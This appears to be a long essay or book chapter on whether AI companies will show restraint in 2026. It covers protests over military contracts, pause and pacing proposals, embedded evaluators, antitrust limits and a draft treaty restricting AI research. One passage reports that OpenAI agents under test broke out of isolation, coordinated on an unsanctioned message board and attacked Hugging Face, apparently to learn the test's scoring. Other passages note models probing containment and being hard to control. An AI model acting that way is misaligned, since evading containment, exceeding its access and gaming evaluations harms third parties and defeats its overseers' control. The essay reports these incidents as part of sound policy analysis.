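Sahoo and colleagues want institutions to create a formal veto over the transfer or deployment of research. A committee could use it when, for example, military use was a credible prospect, and the rules would include appeals and protection against retaliation. Their model assumes, rather than derives, that the veto raises restraint to whatever level the committee enforces. A veto inside Google would have made the 2018 decision harder to reverse, but it wouldn't have bound Palantir.

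### Military contracts in 2026

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, because it wanted to exclude domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. More than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting these limits by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 had signed by 10 March. In the letter, quoted in Reece (2026), the signatories accused the government of trying to divide the companies by exploiting each one's fear that its rivals would yield. They argued that this could succeed only while employees at each company were unsure of the others' position, and they hoped that signing together would remove that doubt.

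This is the same problem as in the version of the two-laboratory game where each side wants to hold back but doubts the other will. The letter gave employees better evidence about each other, but much less about their managers, who made the decisions. Hours after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a designation it had previously used only for foreign companies. Anthropic sued, and more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in its support.

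Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on OpenAI's hardware, resigned over the agreement, other employees objected, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. It's hard to say how much Kalinowski's resignation contributed to this. The Decoder (2026) notes that she was not a researcher, so OpenAI had not lost any of its scarce research staff.

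Google's employees had less success. In April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the agreement when the news leaked, and the total later reached about a thousand, a quarter of the number who had opposed Maven. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. According to the contract, Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts said the Pentagon could not be forced to respect this.

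Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, gives several reasons why employees had lost influence. Layoffs had made technology workers less secure. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after that protest, making it harder to organise. Many staff hadn't heard about the new contract. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and Anthropic's experience showed what might happen to a company that refused.

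### Resigning, speaking out and joining a union

When a researcher resigns, the company loses a worker, but it also loses a critic who could see what was happening inside. A resignation therefore tends to achieve more when the person leaving can speak freely or when colleagues take up the complaint. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) found it notable that important staff still at the company publicly agreed.

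Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned that October over Google's military contracts. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced its agreement with the Pentagon, using sick leave and holiday. She also published DeepMind's employment terms, which barred staff for life from disparaging the company. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, says that DeepMind is now looking to amend those clauses in existing contracts. This would help, because outsiders can't punish what they never hear about, but it wouldn't change the military contracts.

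Whistleblower laws help little in a dispute like the one over Project Maven. California's frontier AI law, as enacted in 2025, forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and an engineer who thinks a lawful Pentagon contract is immoral has no violation to report. Such laws are more promising where a company has broken a rule that officials can enforce.

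DeepMind's employees in London are also trying to form a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that on 12 November two unions asked a government body, the Central Arbitration Committee, to allow a ballot. About 1,000 employees would qualify, or 1,200 by Steinhorn's count. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that would let armies automate killing. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind holds that staff can bargain over matters such as hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts they work on.

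Even if the union wins a right to refuse, that right might not stop a project. If 90% of 1,200 employees declined to work on it, 120 would still be available, and the project might need only 20. To stop it, the refusers would have to include people with skills that the others lacked. A strike could put more pressure on DeepMind because it would also interrupt work unrelated to the army.

### Refusal when AI does more of the research

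Automated research could make refusal either more or less damaging to an employer, depending on how much supervision the AI agents need. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and gets 3.1 workdays from its agents for each human workday, as OpenAI did in August 2026. Its daily total is 410 workdays. If 20 researchers leave and the others can't supervise any more agents, the total falls by 20%, to 328. If the remaining 80 can supervise all the agents, it falls by only about 5%, to 390.

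In the first case, each researcher who leaves takes away 4.1 workdays, so a refusal hurts more than it did before there were agents. OpenAI's agents still often need human help with longer tasks, which suggests that experienced researchers keep much of their bargaining power for now, though they would lose it as the agents improved. Some DeepMind employees told Steinhorn they want a union before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable.

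Employees can lose influence even earlier if managers merely expect to replace them. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff cuts caused by automation had already made it harder to mount the kind of protest that ended Google's work on Maven. Automation may weaken boycotts by outsiders less. KAIST could use agents to do some of its foreign collaborators' work, but it would still want those collaborators to visit, invite its staff and treat it as a respectable university.

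## Calls from AI researchers to slow down, 2023 to 2026

The employees who protested over Project Maven wanted their company to turn down one kind of work. Other AI researchers have asked the whole industry to increase its models' capabilities more slowly. This is harder for a company to do alone, because it may lose its place at the frontier rather than a single contract.

### A six-month pause that nobody took

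On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories couldn't arrange that quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and other AI research could continue.

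More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. No laboratory paused. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he was criticising the letter when he said it, and a laboratory between training runs could meet its terms without intending to.

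The signatories never defined "more powerful than GPT-4", and nobody had the job of checking. Few of the people who signed in 2023 were in charge of a large training run, so most could not carry out a pause themselves. In contrast, the researchers who boycotted KAIST could refuse to visit, and the biologists who wrote the Berg letter could postpone their own experiments.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had a different objection. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling more capable ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

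This is a fair point about laboratory research, but the signatories also wanted time to write safety protocols and arrange outside audits, neither of which depended on better models. More than three years later, the companies and the American government are still working on both.

### What 1,171 employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies made a more modest request in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By 29 July, 1,171 of them had signed it, and by August more than 1,300 had.

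The signatories noted that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody knows how much this would speed up progress, but capabilities might improve faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Industry, governments and society may therefore need "the option to buy time". Companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the technical and political tools to slow all frontier AI development at once. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

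The signatories asked for someone to build a way to slow AI development, but did not say when it should be used. This probably helped to collect signatures, since people who think the industry should slow down now and people who think it may never need to could both support the request. It also meant that no company had to change anything immediately.

The names are more striking than the request, because several of the signatories help decide what their companies train, which most of the 2023 signatories did not. They include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer; Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic; Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI; and Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

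Leo Gao of OpenAI gave one reason why people with that much influence would ask a government to act. He wrote in a comment on the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped to establish common knowledge that the field may need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge is something everybody knows, knows that the others know, and so on. It could help in the version of the two-laboratory game where each side would slow down if it trusted the other. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

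### The break-in at Hugging Face and Amodei's plan

That same month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored.

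Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same disregard for instructions could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also believes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems now help to build their successors. This is called recursive self-improvement. These two concerns changed his mind about slowing down, and in September he proposed three steps:

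1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

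Amodei calls this pacing. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, Martin says in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Altman said that weekend that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public. But agreeing that the industry should slow down is much easier than agreeing on who will do it, when they will start and by how much. Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't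 take advantage.

### Five principles and a waiting period

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sketches a law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
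- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.
- Companies would have to hold back models that reached certain levels of capability until safety and security had improved to match.

He also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

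The speed limit is the most concrete of these proposals. Amodei suggests that a company that finishes a much more capable model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. An agency could extend the wait.

This would slow a company down by less than the length of the wait. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a company needs 240 days to build its next model with the tools it has, but could do it in 120 with the help of a model it has just finished. If it has to wait 60 days before using the new model, it does a quarter of the work at the old speed, and the rest takes another 90 days. The whole job takes 150 days instead of 120, so the 60-day wait costs 30 days. In general,

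delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

where *w* is the length of the wait and *s* is how many times faster the new model makes the research. If the new model speeds up research by only 10%, a 60-day wait costs about 5 days, but if it speeds up research tenfold, the wait costs 54. I like this about the rule, since it does the most when self-improvement is fastest.

It also depends on what counts as a "much more capable" model. A company could make twenty small improvements, none of them large enough to trigger the wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, generously assumes that the wait would apply to every improvement from January 2027. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would then delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar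 work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

### What each company has promised and done

No company has yet promised to slow down in a way that a rival could enforce. The commitments that exist are narrower:

| Company | Commitments of its own | Steps taken so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Lasting access for embedded evaluators; a trial of a 14-day waiting period; a six-week delay to one pretraining run | Admitted six METR staff in October; slowed some training |
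| OpenAI | No live internet access during frontier training; a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release | Paused some training in August; paused work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October |
| Google and xAI | None comparable that they have announced, beyond their leaders' support for pacing | Signed the White House accord of 29 September |

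OpenAI's pauses come closest so far to what the 2023 letter asked for. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). A month later a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company's strongest models now continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based written arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use.

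OpenAI, a leading company, stopped its most valuable work without waiting for its rivals, which nobody did in 2023. But it stopped to repair its own containment, and restarted once it had. A company might do that purely in its own interest, much as an airline grounds its planes after finding a crack, so we can't infer that OpenAI would stop because of a danger that all the companies were creating together.

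Anthropic's six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, probably matters less than the 14-day waiting period. Research continues during the six weeks, and Lifland estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though that may be slightly too low. This fits what happened in August, when OpenAI restricted its Astra model and most of the idle chips went to other models. Lifland expects the waiting period to have a much larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and give the company practice before it needs a longer wait.

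### Whom the evaluators answer to

An embedded evaluator works inside a company and can see roughly what an employee sees. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff. They can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and look for dangers it has missed.

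Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The team's six members have company desks and equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can remove confidential information from what they publish. METR may then tell readers that Anthropic removed something and whether an important finding depended on it.

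Anthropic soon used that power. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative for those conclusions. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers.

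The access was still worth having. Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speed-up that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but a reader would hardly have guessed that the company was so close to a doubling.

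Anthropic had set a threshold for early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for saying that they might have crossed it.

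METR's staff don't work for Anthropic. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies or from donors acting for their employees, though it makes extensive use of free access to the companies' models. Accenture, a large consulting firm that will also supply evaluators, by contrast earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic's conditions for independence include holding no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially. Anthropic admits that nobody has settled how to fund evaluators, what they should see or how they should report.

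Neither METR nor Accenture can order Anthropic to do anything. If METR found that the company had broken a promise, it could say so publicly, and Anthropic could then end the arrangement. In prisoner's dilemma terms, embedded evaluators make defection much more likely to be detected, but the penalty is still bad publicity.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of the talk about verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. They report their models' scores on tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), but training may just have taught the models to do well on the tests. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's study of the GPT-2 release and now runs policy at Hugging Face, likewise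 said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

An embedded evaluator can probably tell from usage records whether a company waited 14 days before using a new model for research, but whether the model is safe enough to use on the fifteenth day is a scientific question that nobody can answer with much confidence. Companies that want rivals to trust their promises would do better to promise things that can be checked against records, such as a waiting period.

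Redactions create another difficulty, because the evidence that would reassure a competitor may also help it compete. A shared evaluator could avoid this problem by telling each company whether the others had kept their commitments, without revealing how they train their models. METR would be a natural candidate because it has carried out trial assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But each company would have to trust its most valuable secrets to about six visitors who also knew its rivals' secrets.

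### Why rivals can't simply agree

Companies that agree to slow down, even sincerely, risk violating American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that jointly hold back better products restrict what their customers can buy. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled that year.

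Good intentions may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering could endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. AI companies could argue that a limit on unsafe training is more like a technical safety standard, which courts treat more leniently. A cautious lawyer would still worry, since anyone who loses business through an illegal agreement can sue for three times the loss.

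Antitrust law still leaves companies some options. Each company may slow down on its own and say so publicly. Competitors may also lobby the government together for a rule that they couldn't lawfully agree on in private. Asking Washington for help was therefore legally much safer than having Pachocki, Amodei and Sekhon agree among themselves on next year's training schedule. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan, but only Congress can reliably protect them from private lawsuits. Amodei seems to be referring to these legal limits when he calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging".

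Antitrust law is a real obstacle to the second step of Amodei's plan but hardly any obstacle to the first. It didn't stop Anthropic from admitting METR, and it wouldn't stop Google or Meta from doing the same, so it doesn't excuse everything the companies haven't done.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The text mentions future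 laws or regulations only vaguely.

The White House has since set deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start a month before the standards are settled. That may be sensible if they help to write the standards, but until February they could approve almost any internal controls.

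The accord covers controls but doesn't limit speed, so a company could comply fully while training its next model as fast as its chips allowed. As Basu summarized it, the companies were told to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

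It still has some force behind it. In June the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, so the companies know it can act without a new law. But while NIH could cut off a biologist's grants, it's less clear what the White House would do to a company that hired a lenient auditor.

### Does pacing mainly help Anthropic?

Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he writes but thinks the industry shouldn't design its own supervision. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would require everyone to adopt testing that the company already does. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei offers as a precedent, can do their job because a government put them there and can impose enormous fines. Without that government backing, Karpf expects evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that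 approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed. He adds that an evaluator who sits beside engineers earning five times as much will eventually apply to join them.

Anthropic's $1 billion over five years comes to $200 million a year. That is about 0.5% of what the company would spend annually on compute and infrastructure at last summer's rate, but more than MiniMax's entire annual budget for research compute. A law that required every company to spend the same amount would barely affect the leading companies, but it would stop a firm of MiniMax's size from competing with them. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting companies below the frontier.

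Some of what Amodei wrote in November doesn't fit the view that his company is seeking shelter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and as insisting that a company that obeys it should still be liable for harm it carelessly causes. Industries that write their own rules usually ask for the opposite of both. Amodei also wants embedded evaluators to be compulsory, which would answer Karpf's point about banks if Congress ever passed such a law. Until then METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and Karpf is right about what that means. METR refuses company money, which answers his question about who pays but not his worry about where its staff will want to work next.

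Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, has a more basic objection to the "race to the top" that Amodei wants, in which Anthropic succeeds commercially with good safety practices and so makes rivals copy them. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they rejected know which practice attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. Mowshowitz believes this happens, but notes that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have such influence, which encourages everyone else to go faster too. He thinks even the best company's precautions are still far from adequate, and if so, spreading them doesn't make up for the faster pace.

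### How much time is enough?

Lifland supports risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and calls the November essay a step in the right direction. He and Amodei disagree about how long it will take to learn to build very capable AI safely. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and speaks of gaining a year or two. Lifland thinks researchers will need many years. No American slowdown could last that long without Chinese developers catching up, so Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If that failed, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing to China.

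Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks it can be built safely.

The size of the American lead matters to both of them. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are a few months behind on public tests and perhaps eight months behind on private ones. A slowdown of a year or two would more than erase that lead if Chinese companies kept their present pace. They might slow down too, because followers learn from the leaders' products, as MiniMax did by training on millions of answers from Claude, and a slower frontier would leave them less to copy. The leaders may also be further ahead than their public models indicate. But I doubt that these factors could turn a lead of months into the many years Lifland thinks necessary, so anyone who shares that estimate has to take international agreement seriously.

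The two also differ on what to limit. Lifland would cap the compute that companies may use for AI research, while Amodei prefers to hold back models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. A compute cap is cruder but easier to check, because an inspector can count chip-hours. Amodei's rule targets the danger more directly, but it requires judgments about safety that Cotra says nobody can yet make reliably.

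### How the plan looks from China

Amodei's plan combines restraint at home with export controls that keep advanced chips out of China. From an American point of view the two fit together well, because a longer lead gives companies more time to be careful, but a Chinese official could easily see them as a plan to make the lead permanent in the name of safety. The Decoder described an essay that Amodei published in June as "Cold War logic in AI clothing", because it treats cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that excludes everyone else. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for similar reasons.

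The Toda Peace Institute argued in response to the same June essay that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, a coalition of democracies can't govern them. It wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verifying limits on frontier AI before the next big jump in capability. It also wants a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

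Coordination with China is the third step of Amodei's plan, and in November he welcomed a hotline that the White House had agreed with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is useful even between countries that don't trust each other, but it doesn't commit either of them to slow down. To get that commitment, American negotiators would probably have to offer something China wants, and the obvious candidate is access to chips. Amodei would rather keep restricting China's access to chips, which would leave the negotiators with little to offer. Other writers have gone further and drafted treaties that would restrict research in both countries.

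### Investors and speed

Listed companies also have to explain a slowdown to their shareholders. AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's September essay. Martin notes that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of American national income in 2027, so a slowdown would affect far more people than the shareholders of a few laboratories. Politicians who want growth may side with the investors.

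The two leading companies responded differently. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic still went public on 19 November, in the largest initial public offering on record. Karpf had already said that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

Being publicly listed may help in one respect, because a company that lies to its shareholders about its safety practices can face lawsuits and regulatory action, whereas a private company that misleads the public about them often risks only embarrassment. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so investors can't claim they weren't told. The company is also a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh other people's interests against profit. But securities law only punishes deception.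 If Anthropic openly dropped the 14-day wait because a competitor was catching up, shareholders would have no grounds to sue and might well approve of the decision.

Investors would probably mind a slowdown much less if every company had to make it, because none would fall behind the others. Companies therefore have a commercial reason, as well as the legal one, to prefer a law to a promise.

### Doubts inside the companies

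Some employees now want more than the option to slow down later. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many people at the two companies no longer believe anyone can safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly have models far more capable than the ones they sell, and have found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think these problems can be fixed, while others say training should stop.

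The report doesn't give a number for "many" employees, and people with serious doubts are more likely to talk to a journalist. But the account fits what the companies have disclosed about their own incidents. Any system of self-governance would also rely on these employees to notice a problem first.

According to Axios, staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Anthropic is right about internal use. A company that never sells its best model can still use it to develop the next one. Customers and competitors would then have no product by which to judge the company's progress, and would have to rely on its own reports, leaks, and evaluators whose evidence it can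 redact.

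## A draft treaty that would restrict AI research itself

A company that promises to slow down can drop the promise when a competitor catches up, and the promise doesn't bind anyone else. Governments could instead forbid dangerous AI research by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of such a treaty, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. All four authors work at MIRI. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and they want to postpone it until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

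They offer the draft as a goal to work towards and don't expect governments to sign it soon. Lifland names it as one of two possible models for a deal with China.

### The parties and the limits

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country and would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body would run the system day to day. In an emergency, its director could immediately change a limit for up to 30 days.

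Countries outside the coalition would normally be unable to buy AI chips from its members. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. If a country or group seemed about to build superintelligence, members could start with sanctions and go as far as sabotage or air strikes.

The table sets out the main limits. The rental costs assume, as before, $2 an hour for each chip and 30% utilisation.

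| Activity | Rule | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Over $1.9 million |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it | $19,000 to $1.9 million |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted | Under $19,000 |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned | Over $190,000 |
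| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, together | Only in a declared and monitored facility | About $500,000 to buy 16 |

These limits are low. Training Koonin's model, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, would take about six times the computation at which the ban begins. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

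The limits on training and on chips support each other. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used efficiently, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small, undeclared cluster could therefore easily do unrestricted training but would find it impractical to train a banned model.

### Why limits on compute lead to limits on research

Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the draft's limit. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, somebody could train an equally capable model within the limit after

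log 500 ÷ log 3 = 5.7 years.

If the requirement fell tenfold a year, the wait would be 2.7 years. Any fixed limit has this problem.

Officials could lower the limits each year instead. But at the threefold rate, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The authors doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

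They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A completely different approach to AI might need very little compute.

The draft would therefore restrict research into:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
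- ways to spread training across many sites, or otherwise evade the limits;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Member countries could not fund, host, teach or publish the banned work.

Chip limits would slow research even without a research ban, because companies now choose their methods through very large experiments. But the limits would miss a lot of research that needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Under the draft, anyone could own a cluster that size without telling the authorities.

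### How inspectors would look for forbidden research

Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explained the rules and punished violations. The United States and China would interview people who had done restricted work and track where they worked, in effect keeping a register of them. They would also place auditors in organisations whose permitted work resembled the banned kind.

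Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people can advance the frontier. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. But millions more have basic AI skills, and the authorities couldn't interview them all.

Whistleblowers would get anonymous reporting channels, protection from retaliation, and asylum for themselves and their families. Employers couldn't use confidentiality agreements to silence them. Scher also suggests paying them, as the American securities regulator does. The regulator gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A reporting channel might have helped the people around He Jiankui who didn't know whom to tell.

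Intelligence agencies would use satellites, intercepted messages and informants to look for secret projects, and the parties would promise not to obstruct this surveillance. A country could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve it unanimously, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse such an inspection, though no country has ever requested one.

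Scher lists 28 measures, including lie detectors, sting operations and software that monitors researchers' computers. I find checking the training code used at large, declared sites the most useful. A group might invent a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would need far more chips to get the full benefit. If it used a monitored site, inspectors could notice an unfamiliar method in its code. They would miss a group that also had a large secret site.

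### What the authors concede

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. On the assumptions in the table, 1,000 H100s could do about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, which is about nine times the draft's limit and a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

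A ban that some researchers broke could still slow research a great deal. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut the effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, methods would improve by a factor of 3^0.1, or about 12%, each year. A model like Grok 4 would then fit under the limit after 57 years instead of 5.7. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the people willing to break the law might be unusually able or have a government behind them.

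They might also have AI agents. Scher and colleagues focused the draft on training because, when they wrote it, they thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research. Agents now do much of the work at OpenAI, and a group could run Amazon Ergo on about 14 chips, few enough to escape monitoring. Scher and colleagues would consider lowering the limit to eight chips, but developers can also compress models to fit into less memory.

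When AI agents do the research, there are also fewer people who could inform on a project, but Scher points out that monitoring agents raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

### The part left for researchers' own norms

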